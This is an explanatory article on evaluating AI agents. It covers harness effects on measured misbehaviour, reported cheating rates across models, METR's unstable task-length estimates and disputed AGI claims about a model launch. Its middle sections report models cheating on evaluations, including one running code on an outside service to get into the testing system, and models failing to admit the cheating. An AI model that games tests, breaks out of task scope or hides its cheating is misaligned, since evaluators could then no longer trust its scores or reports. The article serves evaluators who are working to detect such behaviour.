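Sol's rate of misbehaviour was about nine times Astra's without the Auto-review check, but only a little over twice Astra's with it. A customer who always uses Auto-review can reasonably look at the rates measured with it, but a company that connects Sol to its own software may have no such check, so it needs the rates measured without it.

Diagnosing a failure also requires testing the system with parts removed. If an agent deletes the wrong file, its developer needs to know whether the model made a bad decision, the harness omitted a warning, or a tool returned false information. Better review might prevent the accident without fixing the model's judgement, so the same mistake could happen in another product. Testing the model without its harness and tools can help find the cause, even if nobody would use it that way.

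### Scores won by cheating

Tools also give a model more ways to cheat, since it can sometimes use them to search the web for a published answer or read the files of the program that grades it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it breaks a task's rules, or goes outside the task's scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. In one case, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system.

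Cheating can make a score almost meaningless. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For Sol, the answer depended on what METR did with runs in which it cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | About 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

R&D World reports that the middle estimate had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of what Sol could do.

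None of these treatments fixes the problem. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure, METR's usual rule, may be too harsh, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving the runs out meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks. If models cheat mostly on hard tasks, excluding those runs also makes the test easier.

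The better remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. Using a questioner who doesn't know the answer prevents this, just as running the grading program on a separate machine keeps it from leaking answers to the agent. Testers still have to read the records of what the agent did, since they won't think of every loophole in advance. Asking the model whether it cheated is not enough, because AISI found that models often failed to admit cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

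Some recent models cheat much less. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1%, Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8%. Two models with the same test score may therefore deserve very different amounts of trust.

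An agent that cheats at a rate of 0.8% would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities like those in the test. At 4.1%, it would be almost certain to cheat at least once. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says the rate should be "very close to 0%" because agents meet such opportunities many times a day.

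A model's cheating rate also depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that in October, the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench gave Opus 5.5 a cheating probability of 11% and the next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, 39%. An older test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found rates of only 0% to 13.9% among 13 models. The tests cover different models and give them different opportunities to cheat, so an evaluator can't use the cheating rate from one to correct a score on another. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. An evaluator who uses such instructions should report them as part of the system.

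### The AGI claims of September 2026

The launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows what happens when people skip these decisions. OpenAI welcomed the public to the "AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more careful at a briefing, where he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*), though he also said he personally thought it had arrived. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

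TechSpot notes that this was Huang's second such announcement that year. Unlike the second, the first came with a definition, though a strange one. R&D World reports that Huang meant an agent that builds a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he said 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia. OpenAI and Nvidia both profit from excitement about AI, which is a good reason to want a test that someone else chose, though it doesn't make their claims false.

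AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after the launch, found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests and concluded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The review also helps separate Astra's results from those of other OpenAI systems. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the claims, but a stronger internal model had produced it, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The review also notes that its evidence for Turing's conversation test comes from earlier GPT models. The proof and the conversation-test evidence could support an argument that OpenAI as a whole has built AGI, but not that Astra itself is AGI.

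Most of the professional tests lack a human comparison. OpenAI's charter defines AGI roughly as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. Information Age quotes Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, who thinks OpenAI's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra. The launch table gives Astra 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests automated office work, but compares it only with other models. Without scores for people given the same software and time, nobody can tell whether an employee would score above or below 41.4%.

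Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. He is probably right, but a few silly failures wouldn't prove that Astra lacks general intelligence, because people have blind spots too. A missing ability that affects a whole class of tasks, such as learning over months, is much better evidence.

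The research company Forrester wrote down its definition of AGI in advance, in August 2025. It defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra qualifies, but concedes that what Astra learns "dies with the run". Forrester's first stage of AGI only has to work in one domain under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the word "general". Forrester also writes that Astra built its own Python libraries while scoring 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize observed those libraries in a separate experiment with a code sandbox, so Forrester has combined one system's score with another system's behaviour.

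The evidence supports a narrower claim, that Astra learns short, unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people who finish them when OpenAI's harness preserves its reasoning. To support the larger claim under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, OpenAI could have outsiders run all ten sets of tests on Astra, with and without its notes and search. The memory tests would need to run for at least several weeks and should include people who are allowed to keep their own notes.
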